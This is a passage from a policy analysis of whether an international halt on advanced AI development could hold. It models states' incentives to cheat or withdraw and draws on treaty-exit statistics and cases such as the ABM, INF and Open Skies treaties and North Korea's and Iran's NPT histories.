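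They put a covert project's chance of winning below 10% in this scenario and conclude that it would not be worth attempting. A reader who quoted that estimate on the AI Futures Project blog objected that China would benefit from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The objection is fair and applies to any halt. A state that cheats while remaining a party still gains from its rival's restraint, so it may accept a low chance of success that it would refuse if it had to leave first.

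The plan's greatest weakness may be that computing power keeps accumulating while AI capabilities are held back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to building with flammable material in the path of a fire. In the story, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times faster than it would have before the deal. By 2040 it would run about 600 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

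Each government would know this about the other. If a rival could gain a decisive lead within days, a government that merely suspected cheating would be tempted to move first. This is the same problem as Gan's shrinking response window, but with far less time to react.

Gan's dates do not apply directly to Plan A, though. The one-year training pause of 2029 would fit within the 18.9 months. The five-year pause from 2035 would not, but it comes at the end of Gan's capability scale, whereas the modelled pause comes at the beginning. Plan A also makes the rivals more alike by publishing algorithms and letting China catch up, and in Gan's model that similarity shortens the response window. But inspectors inside every large data centre should detect cheating far more often than 32% of the time.

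Plan A suggests that a simple halt would not last much longer. It says an indefinite shutdown might be even better than its own proposal, but "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", as quoted by Hamamoto. It favors continuing to develop AI carefully during the deal, partly so that more safety research is complete if the race resumes.

### Two readings of activation

The finding that activates a halt is evidence of danger, so it raises q, the added risk, which favours staying. But a model that dangerous is probably also very capable, so a decisive military or economic advantage seems within reach. This raises G, the gain from racing, and gives states a reason to leave.

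The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that before the finding G was 100 and q was 8%, with L still at 1,000, so an exit cost of 20 would have kept the government in. If the finding raises G to 140 and q to 12%, the government still needs an exit cost of 20. G and the expected loss, qL, have both risen by 40, so the halt is no easier to keep even though the stakes are higher.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state that takes fewer precautions moves faster, so danger and speed rise together. If the risk from racing doubles to 30%, two equal states will keep a mutual pause once C reaches 0.58, down from 1.59. But a state will pause while its rival races only if C is at least 21, up from 8.86. More dangerous AI would therefore make a halt easier to keep between states that trust each other, but harder between states that don't.

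The authors believe the first reading is becoming more common. They point to public statements by leading AI scientists, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they are weak evidence of how much governments think they could gain from ASI. The authors also note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a prominent call for a ban in October 2025.

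Governments that agreed about the danger would still disagree about power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites or who benefits after a slowdown. The terms that would attract China to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the most likely to put off the United States. This dispute would sharpen when the halt took effect, because the state with the most capable model would be giving up the most visible advantage.

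The hardest case is when two governments read the same evidence differently. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about C to future work, and Gan assumes that both governments know the payoffs and that findings of cheating are public and true. The next table applies the first model's formulas to each government separately, for equal states with the original 15% risk.

| How bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be (C) | If the rival will certainly pause | If the rival will certainly race | Chance of the rival pausing that makes it worth staying |
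|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | Pause | Race | At least 79% |
| 5 | Pause | Race | At least 20% |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | Any |

If both governments put C at 5, each will stay in the halt even if it thinks the other is more likely than not to cheat. But suppose one government reads activation mainly as a warning and puts C at 5, while the other thinks the testers have exaggerated and puts it at 1. The sceptical government will race whatever its rival does. If the worried government realises this, it will race too. It still believes that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, but it concludes that staying would forfeit the race and remove very little of the risk.

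The worried government would try to persuade the sceptical one. It could share the test results, but detailed evidence that a model is dangerous might also help a rival to build one. A conditional halt would also share a weakness that Forethought identifies in Plan A, which depends on both countries remaining convinced of the danger through changes of president and swings in public opinion. A government that signed because it never expected the halt to take effect would be sceptical from the start.

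A penalty for leaving could keep the sceptical government in the halt even if it remained sceptical. In the formulas, where a safe victory is worth 1, a government that puts C at 1 gains only about 0.07 by breaking a mutual pause. A penalty of that size would be enough to stop it, and the worried government could then stay as well. If the sceptic expected its rival to race, the penalty would have to be about 0.22. If it thought racing carried no risk but still offered the same speed, it would gain about 0.32 by racing even if its rival had paused.

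## How often do states leave treaties, and what predicts it?

Formal models of an AI pause rely on assumed payoffs, but several researchers have counted actual treaty exits and looked for patterns. Governments have left treaties well over a thousand times since 1945, though the overall rate is very low. Because most treaties require little of their members, the few arms-control treaties that states left after the limits had become burdensome are a better guide to a halt.

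### What the counts cover

Laurence Helfer, a law professor, made the first large count in 2005. He found about 1,550 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. States ratified such treaties about 32,000 times in the same period, or roughly 21 times for every withdrawal. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member through withdrawal. Helfer showed that exit was nonetheless routine, although lawyers had tended to treat it as a freak event. Since 1975, a state had left some multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

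Many of these exits mean little. Helfer sorts them into four kinds:

- A state leaves in protest against a rule or an institution, as three Caribbean countries did in the late 1990s after human rights bodies had in effect abolished their death penalty.
- A state leaves, or threatens to, in order to gain leverage over the other members.
- Other states force the exit. The European Union, for example, told countries that wanted to join it to give up their investment treaties with the United States.
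- A state leaves an old treaty because it is joining a newer one on the same subject.

The last kind often happens automatically and does not reduce what the state has promised, so a count that includes it overstates how often governments abandon commitments.

In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt separates unilateral exits, in which one state leaves and the others remain bound, from other withdrawals. His data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Only 572 of the withdrawals were unilateral, fewer than one per hundred ratifications. Schmidt narrowed these to 222 initial exits to exclude states that were following another state out.

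Dividing the initial exits by the number of treaties on each subject gives a rough idea of which kinds of treaties lose members. Some treaties fall under more than one subject.

| Subject | Treaties | Initial unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |

Security treaties look very durable in Schmidt's data, but the figure is less reassuring than it seems because it leaves out bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty and the American-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles. The data also end in 2010, before most of the recent arms-control exits, and don't count governments that stop complying without giving notice.

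Treaties can also lapse without any state leaving, and a count of withdrawals would not include these cases. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, by Masters and Baumgartner, reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired.

The other large body of work concerns international organisations. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched news reports and archives for every exit from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. They found 387 withdrawals by 127 countries, and another 101 cases in which an organisation suspended a member. They reported on the political science site Good Authority that withdrawals occurred in 2% of country-years, so about one country in fifty left an organisation in an average year. Since a country typically belongs to dozens of organisations, its chance of leaving any particular one in a given year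 is a small fraction of 1%.

They also found that the rate had not risen in recent years, although it may soon. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six of these are formal organisations of the kind in the data, but the United States had never before left more than two such organisations in one year.

An AI halt might not create such an organisation. The dataset covers only organisations with at least three members, a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat, so it excludes New START and most other arms-control treaties between two countries. A halt run by a network of national safety institutes, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would probably not qualify either.

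Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how often treaties include exit clauses and how long the notice periods are, but not how often states use the clauses. In a random sample of 142 treaties, 60% had an exit clause, according to Helfer's summary. Most treaties in the sample were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral ones. Human rights treaties almost always had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not, so a halt treaty without one would not be unusual among security agreements.

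### Which predictors hold up

Disagreement with the other members is the most consistent predictor of exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a country becomes more likely to leave an organisation as its policy preferences move away from the average member's. Such a country dislikes more of what the organisation does and has fewer allies to help change it. They first found this in an analysis of about 200 withdrawals since 1945, and it held when they extended the data back to 1914.

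Declining power also predicts exit. In their policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) argue that a declining country has reason to force a decision now, while it has more bargaining power than it will have later, whereas a rising country does better to wait.

In Roussel and colleagues' game, the laggard is more likely than the leader to leave a halt. The bargaining argument is a reason to watch a leader whose advantage is shrinking. Both could be right at different times, since a leader might threaten to leave to get better terms while it is still ahead, and a laggard might leave to catch up.

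The evidence on whether one state's exit prompts others is less settled. In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ranked this contagion among the main factors, and Schmidt relied on that result when he restricted his analysis to initial exits. In the 2026 brief, however, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that contagion is not the norm. They now think exits often cluster because a geopolitical crisis affects several countries at once, or because one country leaves several organisations after a change at home. The exception is founding members, whose departure can lead others to leave. A halt that lost the United States or China would be losing a member of this kind.

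Changes of government clearly matter in some cases. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden and then announced a third exit under Trump. All three American arms-control exits described below took place under Republican presidents. But in the statistical studies, a change of government does not rank among the main causes of withdrawal, perhaps because governments change often but rarely withdraw from treaties.

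Several popular explanations do not predict withdrawal. Populist leaders complain more about international organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate, and nationalism does not predict exits across countries and decades either. States are also no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers. This last finding is encouraging for a halt, which would need intrusive inspections, but governments that dislike inspections may never join such organisations.

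According to the brief, about 90% of threats to leave are not carried out. Good Authority reports that two-thirds of actual withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. In 2018, for instance, the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. The administration won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the exit before the waiting period ended. About half of the countries that leave an organisation later return.

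Members of a halt should therefore expect more threats to leave than actual exits, but they could not take the threats as lightly as postal officials can. A country that left a halt for a year might return with a model that the halt was meant to prevent, whereas a country that returns to UNESCO after twenty years has done little lasting harm. During the notice period, the other members would have to decide whether the threat was serious, and any that prepared to restart training as a precaution would make the halt more likely to collapse.

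### Five limits that states left

None of these studies measures how much a treaty burdened the state that left it. Finding that out requires looking at individual cases.

The oldest is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to three, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The powers immediately had to scrap ships and abandon others half-built. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan's government demanded an equal ceiling, arguing that the existing one endangered the country's security, and the British and Americans refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one power ended it for all five, but not before the end of 1936.

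Japan waited out the two-year notice period but used it to prepare. Its designers had started on a far larger battleship before the government gave notice, and a shipyard laid down the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. Nobody punished Japan for leaving. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it in 1936, with a clause that let them build bigger ships if a country outside the treaty did so, and they used the clause in 1938.

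Japan fared badly in the arms race that followed. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet, which Japan could not match. War in Europe and Asia explains that decision better than the end of the treaty does. Still, some Japanese admirals had opposed leaving because they thought the treaty restrained American shipyards more than Japanese ones, and they were right. A state behind in AI might make the same mistake if it left a halt to escape an inferior position and so freed a rival with far more computing power to resume development.

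The American exit from the ABM Treaty went more smoothly. The treaty allowed each side a single site with 100 interceptors, and the Bush administration wanted to defend the whole country against terrorists and "rogue states". It gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, the United States began work on interceptor silos in Alaska.

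Russia renounced START II the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, as the Russian parliament had said it might. This did the United States little harm at the time, because START II had never entered into force and the two presidents had signed a different treaty on nuclear weapons three weeks earlier. The exit may have done more harm later. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons built to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American exit, though Russia might have developed some of them anyway.

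The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the ban. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, citing that breach, and left on 2 August. American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States tested a missile of the banned type sixteen days after leaving.

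News Central TV's *Global Arms Control Under Threat, Countries Abandon Treaties* says that the United States and Russia both abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019. This is fair, since Russia announced its own suspension the day after the American notice. If the American accusation was correct, Russia had already been breaking the treaty for years, and the United States, which left openly, was the second to renege. NATO governments blamed Russia and supported the American decision. The United States mainly lost the treaty's restraint on Russia, which could now openly deploy what it had denied having. In 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

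The Open Skies Treaty reduced secrecy by letting its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but it did not limit weapons. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left six months later, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. It then retired its observation aircraft, and the Biden administration chose not to rejoin. Several European allies publicly regretted the exit, but the United States lost little information because it had satellites. Russia also gave six months' notice and left in December 2021. It said that the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their photographs from the United States.

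The most recent exits are from the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025, and all had left by the following February. All five said they were leaving because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the region more dangerous and because Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, was using mines on a large scale. Before the invasion, the ban had been a small burden on them. Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the treaty, and after 2022 many Finns regretted this.

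Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since announced plans to manufacture mines. Humanitarian organisations and the UN Secretary-General condemned the exits, but the five governments have faced no sanctions, and their NATO allies have not treated them differently. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

In all five cases the states that left respected the notice period, and no other party imposed a formal penalty. The longer notice did not stop states from preparing. Before their withdrawals took effect, Japan was designing its ship, and the United States was ready to dig in Alaska and to test a missile. A government leaving a halt could likewise spend its notice period buying chips, building data centres and planning the training run.

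Most of the states that left also blamed another state. The stated reasons for leaving the INF, Open Skies and landmine treaties included Russia's conduct, and those for leaving the ABM Treaty included other countries' missile programmes. Only Japan mainly objected to the limit itself. This pattern only loosely fits the finding about divergent preferences. The landmine ban became riskier for the Baltic states because their neighbour had become more threatening, not because they had come to disagree with the other members about whether landmines are cruel.

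### What the base rate leaves out

A supporter of a halt might prefer to cite the NPT, which has existed since 1970 and has about 190 parties. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Rounded membership figures give an exit rate:

| Period | Average number of parties | Years | Party-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 1980–1989 | 130 | 10 | 1,300 |
| 1990–1999 | 170 | 10 | 1,700 |
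| 2000–2026 | 190 | 27 | 5,130 |
| Total | | | 9,030 |

One exit in about 9,000 party-years is a rate of 0.011% a year. At that rate, the chance that either the United States or China would leave a ten-year halt would be about 0.2%.

That figure is a poor guide to whether states will keep a promise once it goes against their interests, because most parties to the NPT never wanted a nuclear weapon and could not have built one. We can learn nothing about this from Ireland's decades of compliance, for instance. Each such country adds a party-year to the denominator every year, but almost no chance of an exit to the numerator.

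A better estimate would count only governments that wanted a bomb. Seven are known or strongly suspected to have worked towards one while bound by the treaty: Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Romania, Syria and Taiwan. Their efforts total very roughly 120 years, if Iran's count stops in 2003, when American intelligence agencies believe it halted its organised weapons programme. One exit in 120 party-years is 0.8% a year, about 75 times the first rate. At this higher rate, the chance that at least one of two states would leave within ten years is 15%, compared with 0.2% at the first rate.

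Even this rate is based on a single exit, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The denominator also leaves out governments that were tempted but kept their promise, since they left no secret programme to find, and including them would lower the rate. It is probably more useful to know that six of the seven worked on a weapon without ever leaving the treaty, which suggests that a state wanting to escape an AI halt might well prefer secret training to formal withdrawal.

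### How often do states leave once a limit hurts?

Another rough estimate comes from the arms-control cases, counting only the states for which the limit had plainly become a burden by the time any state left: Japan under the naval treaty, the United States under the ABM Treaty, the United States and Russia under both the INF and Open Skies treaties, and the six NATO countries bordering Russia that had accepted the landmine ban. The state formally left in ten of these twelve cases. Russia suspended the INF Treaty instead, and Norway stayed in the landmine ban.

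These treaties are on the list because states left them, so their exit rate of ten in twelve can't be taken as typical. A fair estimate would also include burdensome limits that were not chosen for this reason.

The moratorium on commercial whaling resembles a conditional halt in its timing, because the duty to stop began long after most whaling countries had joined the treaty. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Seven members voted against, so the vote identifies the states that expected to suffer before any of them had decided whether to leave. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later on terms that let it hunt again. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Norway stayed, but used its legal right to object and resumed in 1993. The other four, Brazil, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union,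 gave up commercial whaling.

Two arms-control treaties did better at keeping states in. None of the three nuclear powers that negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty has left it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required eight states to destroy stockpiles they had declared. All eight have stayed, though Syria secretly kept some of its weapons and used them.

| Limit | States for which it was costly | Formally left |
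|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1 | 1 |
| ABM Treaty | 1 | 1 |
| INF Treaty | 2 | 1 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2 | 2 |
| Landmine treaty | 6 | 5 |
| **Treaties chosen because states left** | **12** | **10 (83%)** |
| Whaling moratorium | 7 | 2 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 8 | 0 |
| NPT, governments seeking a bomb | 7 | 1 |
| **Comparison treaties** | **25** | **3 (12%)** |
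| **All** | **37** | **13 (35%)** |

About a third of the states in the table left, but a different choice of treaties could produce almost any figure between 12% and 83%. The ten exits in the first group also represent perhaps only six separate decisions, because the five states that left the landmine treaty closely coordinated their decisions. The United States made three of the six.

Whether states leave a treaty seems to depend more on what kind of sacrifice it requires than on the size of the sacrifice. The nuclear powers stayed in the test ban because they could go on testing underground. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its chemical weapons, but its generals no longer thought they needed the weapons. States mostly left when a limit denied them something that they considered necessary for their defence and could not easily replace. A halt on advanced AI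 would probably do the same, although letting states keep running existing models would reduce the loss, much as underground testing did. If a government came to see the halt as a military handicap, a prudent negotiator might put the chance of its eventually leaving closer to one in two than to one in eight.

There is a strong reason to expect states to stay in an AI halt more reliably than they stayed in these treaties. A state that believed the finding that activated the halt would think it risked destroying itself by resuming dangerous training, a risk that did not come with leaving the ABM Treaty or starting to lay mines. None of the thirteen exits shows how a government behaves when leaving could be fatal to its own population as well as to its rivals.

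The old exits were also slow. Japan kept to the naval ratio for twelve years before giving notice. President Reagan announced plans for a national missile defence in 1983, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another eighteen years. The countries near Russia waited more than three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine to withdraw. If governments took as long to turn against an AI halt, a pause of two or three years might end before anyone left. They might move sooner, because a few months' lead in AI is worth far more to a government than a few months' lead in building battleships.

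## What happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why has Iran stayed?

Of the seven governments that sought a bomb while bound by the NPT, only North Korea announced that it was leaving. It left almost ten years after first giving notice, and the UN Security Council imposed no penalty for its nuclear programme until it had tested a weapon. Iran has threatened to leave since 2004 but remains a party, although the United States and Israel have twice gone to war with it and bombed its nuclear sites.

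### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of two sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

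*NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, reports that North Korea's notice cited two extraordinary events. One was an American-South Korean military exercise, and the other was the IAEA board's demand for an inspection, which North Korea said relied on fabricated American intelligence. So the only state to use the NPT's exit clause gave an attempt to enforce the treaty as one of its reasons for leaving, and a government might cite the activation of an AI halt in the same way.

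The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, which merely called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. The United States opened talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

The dispute became more dangerous in 1994, when North Korea unloaded fuel rods containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs and the United States prepared to attack the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and reported that the North Koreans would negotiate. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme and the United States promised two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil.

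The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted in private talks to enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea later denied it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the seals and cameras from its reactor site at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, who left on the last day of the year. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It claimed to owe only one day's notice because it had already given the rest of the required three months in 1993.

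The Security Council again did nothing. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. In July 2006, the Council required states to stop trading in missile parts with North Korea after it launched several missiles. The Council penalised North Korea for its nuclear programme only after it tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days after the test, and 45 months after the exit, the Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned sales of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile equipment and luxury goods to North Korea and froze assets linked to its weapons programmes.

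### Why China held the Council back

China did the most to limit the Council's response. In 1993 the other four permanent members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons. China would not promise to withhold its veto, so they settled for a weaker resolution. In 2003 China again insisted on negotiations, which it hosted from April.

The Chinese government's motives are uncertain, because the permanent members negotiated in private. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* suggests that in 1993 China wanted to push the United States into talks. Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, argues more harshly in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China and Russia do not mind the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies.

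Ford's explanation is hard to reconcile with China's later votes for Resolution 1718 and every other round of UN sanctions on North Korea up to 2017. A government that mostly feared a war or a collapse on its border would probably have acted as China did, resisting pressure while a deal still seemed possible and accepting limited sanctions after a test. The United States also had little desire for a second crisis in early 2003, weeks before it invaded Iraq.

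For an AI halt, the motive for protecting North Korea may matter less than the fact that one powerful ally was enough to protect it. A smaller state that left a halt could hope for similar protection if either the United States or China found its AI programme useful or feared the state's collapse.

### Did North Korea really leave?

The parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The treaty does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal, and the Vienna Convention mentions only revoking one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give another three months' notice in 2003, and its withdrawal could not have taken effect before 10 April. If it only suspended the notice, it had to wait just the one day that remained.

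North Korea had left the treaty by mid-April 2003 on either view, if a defective notice still counts, as Joyner and Asada believe. Some governments thought that a state already in breach should not be able to leave. Resolution 1718 did not settle whether North Korea had left. It demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which suggests that the exit could still be undone, but it also demanded that North Korea return to the treaty, which suggests that it had already left.

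Diplomats avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. Displaying its nameplate at NPT conferences would have implied that it was, and throwing the nameplate away would have implied that it had validly left. So, as Ford recounts, the nameplate stayed behind the chair's desk. Some UN documents still describe North Korea's status as uncertain, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026).

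This evasion did little practical harm, because other states could see that North Korea was building bombs whatever its legal status. Under an AI halt, doubt about whether a state had left could be more serious. A state that resumed training while still a party would be in material breach, and the others might be entitled to suspend their own duties. If it had lawfully left, there would be no breach, and each remaining party would have to withdraw separately and wait out its own notice period. Governments that wanted to respond quickly would therefore have a reason to deny that the state had left, while those that wanted to preserve the halt might prefer to accept its departure.

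### A notice period that had already run out

In 1993 the notice period gave the United States three months to start negotiations, roughly as the drafters had hoped, and North Korea drew back at the last moment. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* says the three months were meant to let Council members consult, gather information and agree on a response. When the bargain failed in 2003, they had only one day, because North Korea had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993, when it was willing to bargain.

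A state could exploit this in a conditional halt. Suppose it gives notice a month after signing, while the treaty still requires little, and suspends the notice the day before it expires. Nobody is alarmed, because the state keeps complying. Three years later, the safety institutes announce that a model is too close to loss of control. The state immediately revives its notice and lawfully resumes training two days later. Its rivals expected three months to prepare and get two days. Negotiators could prevent this fairly easily by writing that a state may cancel a notice but not pause it, and that any new notice must run for the full three months.

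The notice period would also fail if the other parties did nothing with it. The full three months would have ended in April 2003, and the Security Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until three and a half years later. Another 89 days probably would not have changed the result, although they might have helped diplomats trying to arrange talks.

### What North Korea took with it

North Korea built its weapons only partly with technology it obtained as a treaty member in good standing, contrary to a common complaint about its exit. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that Soviet assistance, including a research reactor and training for scientists, began in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the treaty. The reactor that produced the plutonium was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came from North Korean mines. If the Council had ordered North Korea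 to return everything other countries had supplied because of its membership, there might have been little to return.

North Korea's most important asset was the plutonium in its reactor's fuel rods, produced while the country was a party to the treaty. Inspectors had monitored it for eight years. The treaty had kept the plutonium out of weapons but left it inside the country, so North Korea needed only months to extract it once the inspectors were gone.

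A state leaving an AI halt would start from a similar position. It would keep the chips it had bought, the data centres it had built and the weights of every model it had trained, possibly including the model that triggered the halt. Its computing power could also keep growing during the halt, whereas the plutonium stock frozen under the Agreed Framework stayed the same size.

### Punishment after the test

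The timing of the sanctions probably mattered as much as their severity. Before October 2006, the Council could have tried to deter North Korea from completing a weapon, but afterwards it was asking the country to surrender one. The Council steadily tightened the sanctions until 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons and developed missiles that can cross oceans.

Earlier sanctions might have failed too. By 2003 North Korea was already isolated and had lost its oil deliveries, and its government had let its people endure a famine in the 1990s without changing course. It had little to lose by leaving, because other countries could take away little that the government cared about. The case is therefore only weak evidence that sanctions cannot keep states in treaties, though it is strong evidence that the Security Council may take years to impose them.

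Such a delay would be too long for an AI halt. In Gan's baseline model, a cheating state catches up with the leader within 12 months. If other governments took 45 months to respond, as the Council did, the cheater would have caught up almost three years before they acted.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has still not left, though its politicians have threatened to in nearly every crisis over its nuclear programme. RUSI's *Withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty Is Iran's Last Option* dates the first wave of threats to 2004–2012. The head of Iran's top security council later named withdrawal as one of three possible responses if the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran's threats continued, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iran's impending exit from the NPT* (2020) reported.

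Iran had a much stronger grievance after June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. About ten days later, Iran's president ended cooperation with the inspectors (Meyer 2025, *The Future of Iran's Nuclear Program*) but did not give notice of withdrawal from the treaty. The return of UN sanctions later that year set off another debate about leaving.

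The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The fighting has since died down without a settlement. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted, reportedly by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the alleged non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, because Iran had shut out the inspectors in response (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)).

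Within days, on 20 September, member of parliament Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted a withdrawal bill under the most urgent procedure. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported on 29 September that parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal. By 23 November, members had registered several bills. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said it would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT* (2026).

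The leaders have not agreed. On the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to leave, according to the Chinese edition of Sputnik, another Russian state outlet (*Iran Is Still a Party to the NPT and Has Not Decided to Leave*, 2026). That was the position in late November 2026.

### The case for leaving, as Iranian politicians make it

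Supporters of withdrawal mostly argue that membership has failed to protect Iran. Haji Deligani wrote that after two rounds of attacks, staying in the treaty brings Iran only harm. In 2025 the editor of the conservative newspaper *Kayhan*, quoted in INSS's *Is Iran Heading Toward Leaving the NPT?*, said that two decades of negotiations had not kept the country's nuclear facilities safe.

Others present withdrawal as retaliation. Ebrahim Rezaei, a member of the national security committee, called it the "best response" to increased American economic pressure. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran could reconsider its membership if American and Israeli actions continued, but had made no decision (Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026)). He later said Iran might leave if the fighting resumed.

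Iranian state media have promoted withdrawal. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader. Three days later, Press TV reported that a senior legislator had called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, and a government that wants its threat to be believed has reason to make withdrawal look popular. The coverage is therefore better evidence of what the government wants foreigners to hear than of public opinion.

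The supporters' main argument would also apply to an AI halt. A state accepts limits on its own power partly because it expects to be safer in return. If other members attack or sanction it while it is still a party, it has less to lose by leaving, and its politicians can reasonably ask what it gains by staying. Western governments would answer that Iran had broken its obligations before anyone attacked it. But each side would probably keep to its own account of who broke the bargain first, whatever the IAEA found.

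### Why Iran has stayed so far

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, another member of the national security committee, said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from senior officials, and that even debating withdrawal could harm the country. He argued that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon (Veto's *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026).

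Ardestani speaks for himself, not for the government, but his reasoning is sound for a state that wants a bomb. Leaving the treaty before the bomb was built would reveal the project when it was most vulnerable, so the state would do better to wait until other countries could no longer stop it. A government under an AI halt might likewise train its model in secret and withdraw only when the model was ready, in which case its rivals would receive formal notice only after the breakout was complete.

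The analysts interviewed by DW give several further reasons:

- The notice would invite an attack. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, said that other governments would almost certainly read a withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb or the option of one. Israel and the United States would then have three months to decide what to do about it.
- Iran would lose a useful ambiguity. Shahin Modarres, a security researcher in Rome, argued that by staying in and restricting inspections Iran keeps others guessing about its abilities and intentions. Leaving would turn a dispute about compliance into a declaration of intent.
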